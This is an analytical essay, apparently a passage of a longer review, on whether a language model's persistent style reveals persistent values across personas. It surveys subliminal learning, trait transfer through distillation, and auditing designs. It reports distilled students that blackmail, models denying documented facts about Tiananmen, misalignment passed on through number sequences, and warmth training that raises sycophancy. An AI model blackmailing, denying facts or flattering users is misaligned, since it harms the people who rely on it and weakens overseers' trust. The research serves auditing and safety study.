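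Google DeepMind considers it unlikely that a single variable controls everything typical of Gemini, because the three traits behaved so differently. If one did, someone who recognized Gemini's style could infer the rest. The blackmail seemed to depend on a willingness to play roles. Replacing Gemini's answers to 540 role-play prompts removed the blackmail, but deleting those prompts had almost no effect. The remaining answers could therefore still transmit the trait unless other examples taught the student something different.

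*Open distillation of hereditary traits* tested similar transfers between model families. A base Qwen model was trained on about 19,000 answers by Gemma 3 27B, after a filter had removed every answer with even slight negative emotion. The student still expressed more distress under repeated criticism than a student trained on Llama's answers. It might have learned that it was Gemma and then behaved as it expected Gemma to. To test this, the author also removed every answer that mentioned Gemma or Google. The new student no longer identified as Gemma but was just as negative, so the emotional reaction had transferred without the name.

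In another run, a small Llama base model was trained on answers from a Qwen model that often denies documented facts about subjects such as Tiananmen. Only 4 of the 20,000 answers touched on sensitive Chinese subjects, and the author removed them. Even so, the Llama model denied about 35% of the documented facts after training, up from about 1%. The author notes that answers on politics more generally may have carried the trait. Zhong's Qwen model hadn't adopted Claude's views on China, but it had been trained on far fewer answers and already had firm positions.

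A tendency to lie about Tiananmen can therefore leave a trace in answers about other things. Nobody checked whether the Llama student also wrote like Qwen, so the experiment can't show whether a style classifier would have given any warning.

### Preferences that pass through numbers

Subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues described in 2025, is an extreme form of this transfer in which the training data has no visible relation to the trait. As Gisler, He and Qiu recount in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), a teacher model prompted to love owls wrote sequences of numbers. After training on those numbers, a copy of the network chose the owl as its favorite animal 48 percentage points more often than before. Misaligned teachers also passed on their misalignment through numbers, even after the researchers removed numbers with bad associations.

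Cloud and colleagues explain the effect by the starting point that teacher and student share. A simplified version of the argument goes as follows. Suppose that a small change Δ in the weights gave the teacher its preference, and let the matrix J describe how the network's outputs on number prompts respond to small changes in its weights. The teacher's outputs then differ from the untrained student's by about JΔ. One training step that reduces the squared difference changes the student's weights by ηJᵀJΔ, where η is the learning rate. The overlap between this step and the teacher's change is

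⟨Δ, ηJᵀJΔ⟩ = η‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0.

The step never points away from the teacher's change, and usually points partly toward it, whatever the prompts are about. A student with different starting weights has a different J, so the guarantee no longer holds.

The guarantee isn't strictly required, however. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) trained many pairs of small networks with different animal preferences and settings. Control students learned from an unbiased teacher's numbers, and the researchers counted how many of the other students ended up with a stronger preference than every control.

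| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among those students, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia network | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| One Pythia and one OLMo network | 14% | 2.5 |

A teacmodel's preferences can pass to a student built on an unrelated network, but the effect is usually very small when the student learns from numbers. Tang and colleagues also trained students on the teacher's probabilities instead of its text, and found no consistent advantage when teacher and student were built on the same network. Some of that transfer came from the probabilities the teacher assigned to animal names, which the student could learn from even when no animal appeared in the text.

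In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) identified what the student learns in two open models. The teacher's prompt shifts its activations in roughly one direction, and training on the teacher's numbers shifts the student's activations in nearly the same direction. When they removed that direction from the teacher while it wrote the numbers, students hardly acquired the preference. They also steered teachers toward speaking like a pirate or Shakespeare, and students learned those directions too. A speaking style and a preference can therefore pass to a student in the same way, but each has its own direction, and a student can learn one without the other.

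A preference learned this way can depend heavily on the prompt. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026), a Qwen model trained on a wolf-loving teacher's numbers mentioned wolves in up to 50.4% of its answers when given the system prompt used in training. Without a system prompt, it mentioned them in about 13%, compared with 8.9% before training. A persona prompt also replaces the system prompt, so the pirate might well lose a preference the Assistant had acquired. Nief and colleagues conclude that the whole effect is a fragile product of LoRA, a light fine-tuning method, and report that it disappears when training updates all the weights. Tang and colleagues did find the effect when training all the weights, though in a network of only 160 million parameters.

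### Traces in faithful paraphrases

Numbers have little style, so they can't show whether ordinary wording carries preferences. Gisler and colleagues therefore had GPT-4.1 nano paraphrase 1,000 sentences about subjects such as microscopes and software updates, once with a system prompt saying that it loved dolphins and once with no system prompt. A second model rejected paraphrases that changed the meaning, and a filter removed words connected with dolphins. A copy of GPT-4.1 nano trained on the paraphrases written with the dolphin prompt chose dolphins 19.1 points more often than a copy trained on those written without it.

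Training on faithful paraphrases of claims that dolphins are vicious or ugly raised the preference for dolphins by 18.1 points, almost as much as training on unrelated sentences. For eagles, the gains were 11.1 points with unrelated sentences and 12.8 with insults. The effect was only 2 or 3 points for elephants and wolves, and it was not significant for owls.

The same network wrote both sets of paraphrases, although the two personas preferred different things. A classifier trained to name models would presumably have assigned both sets to GPT-4.1 nano, so the fingerprint wouldn't have revealed the difference in preferences. Something in the wording still carried that difference, but Gisler and colleagues found no obvious clue when they compared the words used in the two sets. "Wave", for instance, appeared five times in the dolphin lover's 10,000 paraphrases and once in the others, always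 where the sentence called for it.

Simple statistics can sometimes capture such traces. Tang and colleagues replaced a biased teacher's numbers with random draws that preserved only how often the teacher used each number. In Pythia networks, these draws passed on 40% to 92% of the preference. A source classifier that counts words uses the same kind of information, so one trained to separate the owl-loving teacher from the neutral teacher might have succeeded. The draws passed on only 5% to 36% in four OLMo networks, and shuffling the numbers removed most of the effect in earlier work on larger chat models, so the trace in those models must depend more on order and context.

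It's also uncertain what kind of trait these students acquire. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) points out that a student that names owls might have picked up the teacher's preference or only the concept of an owl. Experiments with teachers that love owls can't distinguish these possibilities. A teacher that hated owls would help, since a student that had acquired only the concept should still mention owls more often.

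### A persona in yes-or-no answers

In *I Am Large, I Contain Multitudes*, Radmard (2025) found traces of a persona in text with almost no style, without training a student model. Radmard gave a model one of two persona prompts. One told it to give bad advice in a single area, such as medicine or finance, and the other told it to give good advice. After the model had answered some questions in that area, Radmard asked it nonsense questions, such as "Would teaspoons whistle symphonies when magnets learn origami?", and recorded the probabilities of "Yes." and "No."

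These probabilities helped to identify the persona. One answer is weak evidence, but if the answers are independent, their effects on the odds multiply. Suppose the villain answers "yes" to 60% of the questions and the judge to 40%. Each yes then multiplies the odds that the villain is answering by 1.5, and each no divides them by 1.5. A typical run of 100 answers from the villain has 60 yeses and 40 noes, which multiplies the odds by 1.5²⁰, or about 3,300.

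The model itself could also use this information. Radmard put a list of nonsense questions and one persona's answers into a new conversation without the persona prompt. In most cases, the bad adviser's answers made bad advice more probable than random answers to the same questions did. Since the questions were identical, the difference must have come from the pattern of yeses and noes. *I Am Large, I Contain Multitudes* attributes this to the model's tendency to stay consistent with whatever character its context suggests.

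Detecting the effect required a sensitive test. Radmard chose the questions on which the two personas differed most, and measured changes in the probability of prepared answers instead of letting the model answer freely. Results were fairly consistent in Mistral Small 24B but less so in Llama 3.1 8B. Puzzlingly, when Radmard removed the persona prompt before asking Mistral the nonsense questions but left its dangerous advice in the conversation, its answers to those questions made later advice safer. An auditor who looked only for traces of past bad advice could therefore get the direction of the effect wrong.

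Here the same weights produced both personas' answers, as the standard for a counterexample requires. Answers of "Yes." and "No." also leave hardly any room for style to change. Even a reader who knew which model wrote the answers would need to look at the pattern of yeses and noes to tell the two advisers apart.

### Looking for dispositions in text

A detector that reliably responded to changes in disposition could be a better starting point for the argument than style. If it detected no change between the judge and the villain, that would be some evidence that they had the same dispositions.

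Subliminal learning suggests using a student model as the detector. The auditor would have a model paraphrase the same harmless sentences as the judge and as the villain, train a fresh copy of the model on each set, and test whether the villain's copy gives more harmful advice. Reading the trait from the student's weights may make it unnecessary to test the copies' advice. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* does this by comparing the change in the weights with directions that represent words, and cites other work that recovers a hidden trait from the training text alone.

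A difference between the copies would be informative, but finding none would prove little. Preferences for dolphins and eagles passed through paraphrases much better than a preference for owls did, and Blank and colleagues found that preferences for animals with no usable steering direction in the network didn't pass to students at all. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, also report that students sometimes come to prefer something similar, but not identical, to what the teacher preferred. The auditor would also need access to the model's weights or to a fine-tuning service, because transfer to an unrelated network is usually very weak.

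## How much a persistent fingerprint says about values

The weaker version of the argument from style to values claims that a persistent fingerprint makes persistent dispositions more likely. How much more likely depends on how often the fingerprint also persists in models whose dispositions change.

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a model's refusal to explain poisons is invariant across personas, and initially thinks there is a 40% chance that it is. Suppose the fingerprint persists in 98% of models with an invariant disposition and in 95% of the others, and that 80% of the first group and 20% of the others pass a direct behavioral test. These percentages are illustrative, since nobody has measured them. The table applies them to 1,000 imaginary models.

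| Illustrative numbers | Disposition invariant | Disposition not invariant | Share with an invariant disposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| All models | 400 | 600 | 40% |
| Fingerprint persists | 392 | 570 | 41% |
| Passes the direct test | 320 | 120 | 73% |

As before, D stands for a persistent disposition and F for a persistent fingerprint. By Bayes' rule,

Pr(D | F) = (0.98 × 0.40) / (0.98 × 0.40 + 0.95 × 0.60) ≈ 0.41.

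The fingerprint barely changes the auditor's mind, because it is almost as common in the models that would fail the auditor as in those that wouldn't. It appears in 98% of one group and 95% of the other, a ratio of only 1.03, while rates of 80% and 20% give a ratio of 4.

A better classifier wouldn't change this much. Since Pr(F | D) can't be more than 1,

Pr(D | F) ≤ Pr(D) / Pr(F).

In the example, the fingerprint persists in 962 of the 1,000 models, so finding it can't raise the auditor's probability of an invariant disposition above 0.40/0.962, or about 0.42, however the fingerprint relates to the disposition. A missing fingerprint would be more informative, because only 8 of the 38 models without one (21%) have an invariant disposition, but the auditor would rarely meet such a model.

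A fingerprint consists of many features, and many pieces of weak evidence can add up, but the features of a single model's style aren't independent. If a model keeps its favorite phrases when it plays the pirate, it has probably kept its favorite punctuation too, so the punctuation adds little evidence. With the same illustrative ratio of 1.03, it would take about 45 independent features to match the one direct test.

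Direct tests can be just as uninformative if nearly every model passes them. *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (2026) compared the answers of 56 models and about 21,000 people on a 300-item personality questionnaire. The people differed mainly in the traits the questionnaire is supposed to measure, while the models differed mainly in response bias, such as a tendency to agree with any statement. Five models gave the same number for every item, even for items with opposite meanings. A model that did this under every persona would look perfectly invariant, whatever its dispositions were. The illustrative 80% and 20% assume a better test, such as one based on what the model does in varied situations.

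### What would make style informative

A stylistic feature could be good evidence about a disposition if the two varied together across models. Suppose models that use more exclamation marks when playing a villain also help with more crimes. An auditor who had measured this relationship could treat a new model's use of exclamation marks as some evidence of how often it would help with crimes.

How useful the relationship is also depends on where it holds. If it holds across models, it helps an auditor choose between two models for the same role. If it holds across checkpoints, which are saved copies of one network from different points in training, it could warn developers that training has gone wrong. But to find out whether the villain persona shares the judge persona's values, an auditor needs a relationship that holds across personas of the same network.

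In human writing, even the frequency of function words, such as "and", "or" and "upon", correlates with the writer's gender, age group and native language, according to *Who could be behind QAnon?* (2023). Researchers could discover the link with age because writers of different ages use these words at different rates, and researchers could find out the writers' ages without looking at the words.

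The second step, establishing what a stylistic feature means, needs its own evidence. *Experiences Build Characters* (2026) uses stylistic measures of training texts as stand-ins for personality traits, such as frequent imperatives for extraversion and large swings in sentiment between sentences for neuroticism. The paper presents these links as hypotheses. Its rationale for the first is that a model trained on texts with many imperatives learns to write assertively, and that personality classifiers label assertive writing as extraverted. If the classifier's only input is the writing, its output is not independent evidence of how the model behaves.

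A feature that stays the same throughout training can't show what training did to a model's values. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) examined the assistant's voice in OLMo-3, an open model with published checkpoints. A linear probe could recognize the voice from the model's activations at every stage of training, with a peak accuracy of about 94%. The direction for the voice was almost perpendicular to the directions for moral categories, with an average absolute cosine of 0.076 in the base model and 0.085 after post-training, but it had an overlap of 0.51 with a three-dimensional space that represents moral content more broadly. Because the voice was already easy to detect in the base model, an auditor learns little from detecting it about what post-training added.

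### Habits without content and habits that are partly conduct

Some features of style have almost no content. In *Rowling and "Galbraith"*, Patrick Juola, who develops software for identifying authors, gives the example of a salad fork that can be "on", "at" or "to" the left of the plate, all of which describe the same position. Writers settle into one of these habits without meaning anything by it. In 1963, as *Did Mary Shelley Write Frankenstein?* (2026) recounts, Mosteller and Wallace used the frequencies of 70 function words to decide whether James Madison or Alexander Hamilton had written twelve disputed *Federalist* papers. Both men wrote these essays to win support for the same constitution, so the words that distinguished them didn't depend on which side they took.

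Other features are partly conduct. Hedging is a matter of wording, but a model that says "probably" when it isn't sure is also being honest about its uncertainty. A phrase such as "I can't help with that" may identify a model, and it usually means the model has refused. In Roytburg and Ippolito's simulation, the phrases most typical of GLM-4 include "aligns perfectly", while those of Gemma include "stop trying" and "just fancy". A classifier that relies on these phrases is partly measuring how the models treat other agents' ideas.

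One way to separate the two kinds of feature is to change the feature in a finished text and check whether the text still does the same thing. Rewording the fork's position from "on the left" to "to the left" leaves every recommendation, refusal and compliment intact, but deleting the compliments changes what the text does.

For features that are partly conduct, style and disposition overlap by definition. If GLM-4 praises other agents whichever character it plays, the auditor has directly observed a persistent tendency to praise and doesn't need to infer it from style. But the observation covers only praise, and it doesn't show whether the praise is sincere. It gives no reason to think that GLM-4 will refuse to explain a poison when it plays the villain. An inference from style is needed only for dispositions that the feature doesn't already include, and it has the least support in those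 cases.

Measures of style often mix the two kinds. The linguist Douglas Biber's system, which *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* applies to language models, combines 67 grammatical and lexical features into six dimensions. One dimension runs from narrative to non-narrative writing, and another from overt persuasion to neutral exposition. Trying to persuade someone is conduct, so a model's score on that second dimension partly measures conduct. The same study found that most models shifted texts in similar directions, for example from personal involvement toward information. These shared shifts help distinguish models from people but not so much from one another.

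A model's judgments about individual words could also serve as a fingerprint, and they seem closer to values than punctuation is. *Machine individuality* (2026) analyzed models' ratings of words on 14 scales, including morality and emotional tone. After separating out the meanings all the models shared and each model's general tendency to rate high or low, it attributed between 4.8% and 34.0% of the variance, depending on the scale, to a model's own reactions to particular words. The paper leaves open whether these reactions persist in realistic contexts and whether they predict behavior. The ratings could replace a test of what the villain does only if both were true.

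### What an author's style shows about the author's values

Human authors also keep a recognizable style across many characters. In 2013 the *Sunday Times* asked Juola whether J.K. Rowling might have written *The Cuckoo's Calling*, a detective novel by the unknown Robert Galbraith. He divided the book into 11 sections and compared each with one novel by Rowling and one each by Ruth Rendell, P.D. James and Val McDermid. Nine sections were closest to Rowling when he compared pairs of adjacent words. When he compared four-character strings, eight were closest to McDermid and three to Rowling. The other two tests, on word lengths and the 100 most common words, also gave mixed results. Rowling was the only author who came first or second in all four tests.

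Juola roughly estimated that a randomly chosen author had a 1 in 16 chance of matching the book as well, since each test gives an even chance of being in the more similar half of four candidates. The estimate treats the tests as independent, which he admits is a simplification. He called the result suggestive, and Rowling soon confirmed that she was the author. The resemblance was useful evidence of who wrote the book because the other novelists didn't share it, but neither the tests nor her confession showed which of the characters' opinions she held.

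A study of plays shows more directly that an author's style can stay recognizable when the characters disagree. In *Style, statistics, and new models of authorship*, Craig (2009) compared 199 of Shakespeare's characters with 62 of John Fletcher's, each with more than 1,000 words of dialogue. He reduced the frequencies of 40 function words to two scores per character and drew a line halfway between the two authors' averages. All of Shakespeare's characters fell on his side of the line, and 61 of Fletcher's fell on the other. Falstaff, who dismisses honor as a word, was therefore on the same side as Prince Hal, who seeks it in battle.

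Craig chose the 40 words because they separate the two authors, so some of this success was built in. His better test uses *Henry VIII*, which the two men wrote together and which he did not use to choose the words. Three characters, the King, Queen Katherine and Cardinal Wolsey, have at least 1,000 words by each author. For all three, the lines attributed to Shakespeare resembled those of his other characters, and the lines attributed to Fletcher resembled those of Fletcher's. Katherine's style changed with the writer, although she defends the same cause throughout. Falstaff and Hal, by contrast, share one writer's style but have different values.

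Shakespeare presumably had one set of values behind all his characters, just as he had one style, and a defender may cite him in reply. But we believe this about his values because we know what people are like, and we would believe it just as firmly of a playwright whose style was impossible to identify. In the calculation, the probability that an author remains the same person while writing different characters is close to 1 before anyone counts function words. For a network, that probability is what is in dispute, and we can't estimate it by comparing networks with authors.

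The comparison also fails because an author speaks and acts outside the books, so a biographer can check a villain's opinions against the author's letters. A network has nothing comparable outside its characters, since even the Assistant is one of them.

Even style may persist for a different reason in models than in people. Craig suggests that authors remain recognizable partly because people produce language largely unconsciously, and he quotes the painter Georges Braque's remark that style is in a way an "inability to do otherwise". Networks have similar limits, but Tian found that some of them take on another model's style after reading a few of its replies. Shakespeare and Fletcher, by contrast, kept their separate habits with function words even in a joint play, where they had good reason to blend their styles.

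### A study that would test the inference

A decisive study would give the same personas and the same situations to many networks and collect both free text and choices. One team would score the style from passages that contain no decisions, such as the pirate's description of a harbor. Another would score the choices without seeing the prose. The researchers could then fit the same model to each set of scores:

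yₙₚₛ = μ + Nₙ + Pₚ + (NP)ₙₚ + Sₛ + error.

Here y is the score of network n playing persona p in situation s. N is the part of the score that depends on the network, P the part that depends on the persona, and S the part that depends on the situation. NP is the interaction between network and persona, the part specific to a particular network playing a particular persona. A full analysis would also include interactions with the situation, because a villain's and a judge's scores may differ only when there is a chance to do harm.

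If the persona (P) accounts for most of the variation in choices, villains are dangerous on every network, and an auditor should concentrate on the persona. If the network (N) does, some networks are more cautious than others in every role. If the interaction between the two (NP) does, a villain may be harmless on one network and dangerous on another, so the auditor has to test each combination separately.

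A large N doesn't establish invariance, because P and NP also have to stay within a margin. Even a component with a small share of the variance can exceed that margin. In *CoMPASS* (2026), a benchmark of how models reinforce one-sided emotional attachments, the four characters accounted for only 3.1% of the random variation, while 78.9% remained unexplained. But the researchers had decided in advance to call the effect of character negligible only if its standard deviation was less than 15% of the unexplained standard deviation. The ratio was √(3.1/78.9), about 20%, so they reported a minor effect rather than invariance.

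Shares of variance also depend on which models are included. In Roytburg and Ippolito's simulations, the share of variation in comments per post attributable to the model rose from 10.2% with two models to 31.7% with four. A study of values should therefore also report the differences themselves, such as how many more harmful choices the villain makes than the judge.

To test the inference, the researchers would need to measure how much each network's style changes between personas and how much its choices change. Even a complete breakdown of the variance wouldn't provide this test. A persistent style would be evidence of persistent dispositions if the networks with the steadiest style also had the steadiest choices, but not if the two measurements were unrelated. The study would need many networks, because a correlation across eight networks has to exceed about 0.71 to be statistically significant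 at the 5% level, compared with 0.36 across 30. Several sizes of the same model would count for less than the same number of unrelated networks.

Published studies have done parts of this. Roytburg and Ippolito paired every model with every character and analyzed the text, but their main outcome was the number of comments an agent received. *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models* gave several models the same personas and moral questions, but asked them to begin each answer with a number, which doesn't measure their writing style. *The Chameleon's Limit* comes closer, because it analyzes both the linguistic features and the moral answers of its personas. Averaged over seven linguistic features, the persona explained about half of the variation in Qwen3-4B and 17% in MiniMax-M2-Her. It would be useful to check whether the persona also changes Qwen's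 moral answers more than MiniMax's.

*Same Facts, Different Remedy* (2026) shows why each combination needs several samples. Two models rewrote complaints in the voices of different personas, and an automated system then estimated how likely each complaint was to deserve money. For a given complaint, 47% of the variation in the estimates came from systematic differences between the models, and only 1.6% came from persona effects common to both. Another 39% came from particular combinations of complaint, persona and model. Most of that was probably due to chance differences in paraphrasing, but some could be due to the models portraying the same persona differently, and the design couldn't separate the two. The estimates also came from the automated system rather than from the models that wrote the text.

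### Changing style or disposition on purpose

A correlation between steady style and steady values could still be due to something else that steadies both, such as a developer's general care. The study would therefore need two interventions. One would fine-tune a model on texts with a new style but the same recommendations and refusals. The other would change the recommendations and keep the style.

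| Aim of the training | Result | What it would mean |
|---|---|---|
| New style only | Choices stay the same | A change in this style is no warning about this disposition |
| New style only | Choices change | A change in this style may be a warning sign |
| New disposition only | Fingerprint stays the same | A persistent fingerprint is no reassurance about this disposition |
| New disposition only | Fingerprint changes | A persistent fingerprint is some reassurance |

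The cross-imitation experiment made students write more like one model while learning from another, but it measured which model they claimed to be instead of what they chose to do. A closer approach to the style intervention is that of Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025), in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*. They had 3,667 chatbot replies rewritten in a warmer tone with the same content, then fine-tuned five models on them. The warm models made more errors than the originals on all four sets of questions, with increases from 4.9 percentage points on general knowledge to 8.6 on medicine. The average increase was 7.43 points, and it rose to 11 when the user stated a false belief, such as that London is the capital of France. (The abstract gives 10 to 30 points, as does that of the journal version, *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy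 and increase sycophancy*.)

Fine-tuning in general doesn't explain the errors. When Ibrahim and colleagues trained two of the models on cold versions of the same replies, error rates rose by at most 3 points and fell by as much as 13. Asking for warmth in a system prompt also produced more errors, though less consistently. Personas usually work through a prompt too, so an auditor who sees a character become much warmer than the Assistant has some reason to recheck its accuracy.

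The result supports a link between one feature and one disposition, but not every disposition. The warm models refused a standard set of harmful requests about as often as the originals. However, Cheung and Yang (2026), in *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, report that warmth training makes models easier to trick into harmful answers, so the link may depend on how researchers test for it. They also tried training data in which disagreeable users receive warm, calming replies, to find out whether warmth itself or the choice of examples causes this vulnerability.

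Warmth is also more than a matter of style. A warm reply can comfort someone in a way that a neutral one doesn't, and people often soften the truth to spare each other's feelings. A cleaner experiment would change only habits such as the placement of commas or the choice between "while" and "whilst". If that made a model flatter its users more, it would support the inference much more strongly than the warmth experiments do.

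For the disposition intervention, researchers already know how to make a model harmful by fine-tuning. In *Decomposing Behavioral Phase Transitions in LLMs*, Arnold and Lörch track harmful fine-tuning with measures written in plain English and scored by another language model. The same approach, with separate measures for wording and advice, could show whether the two change at the same checkpoint.

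Changing only the disposition may be hard, though. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) compared how a Qwen3 model represents different persona prompts before and after fine-tuning on insecure code. It measured the participation ratio, an estimate of how many directions the differences between personas occupy. If the differences were spread evenly over ten perpendicular directions, the ratio would be 10. The ratio was lower after fine-tuning, especially in the layers just before the output. Training that makes a model harmful may therefore also make its characters more alike. Researchers would have to rule out this collapse before attributing a change in the results to the new disposition alone.
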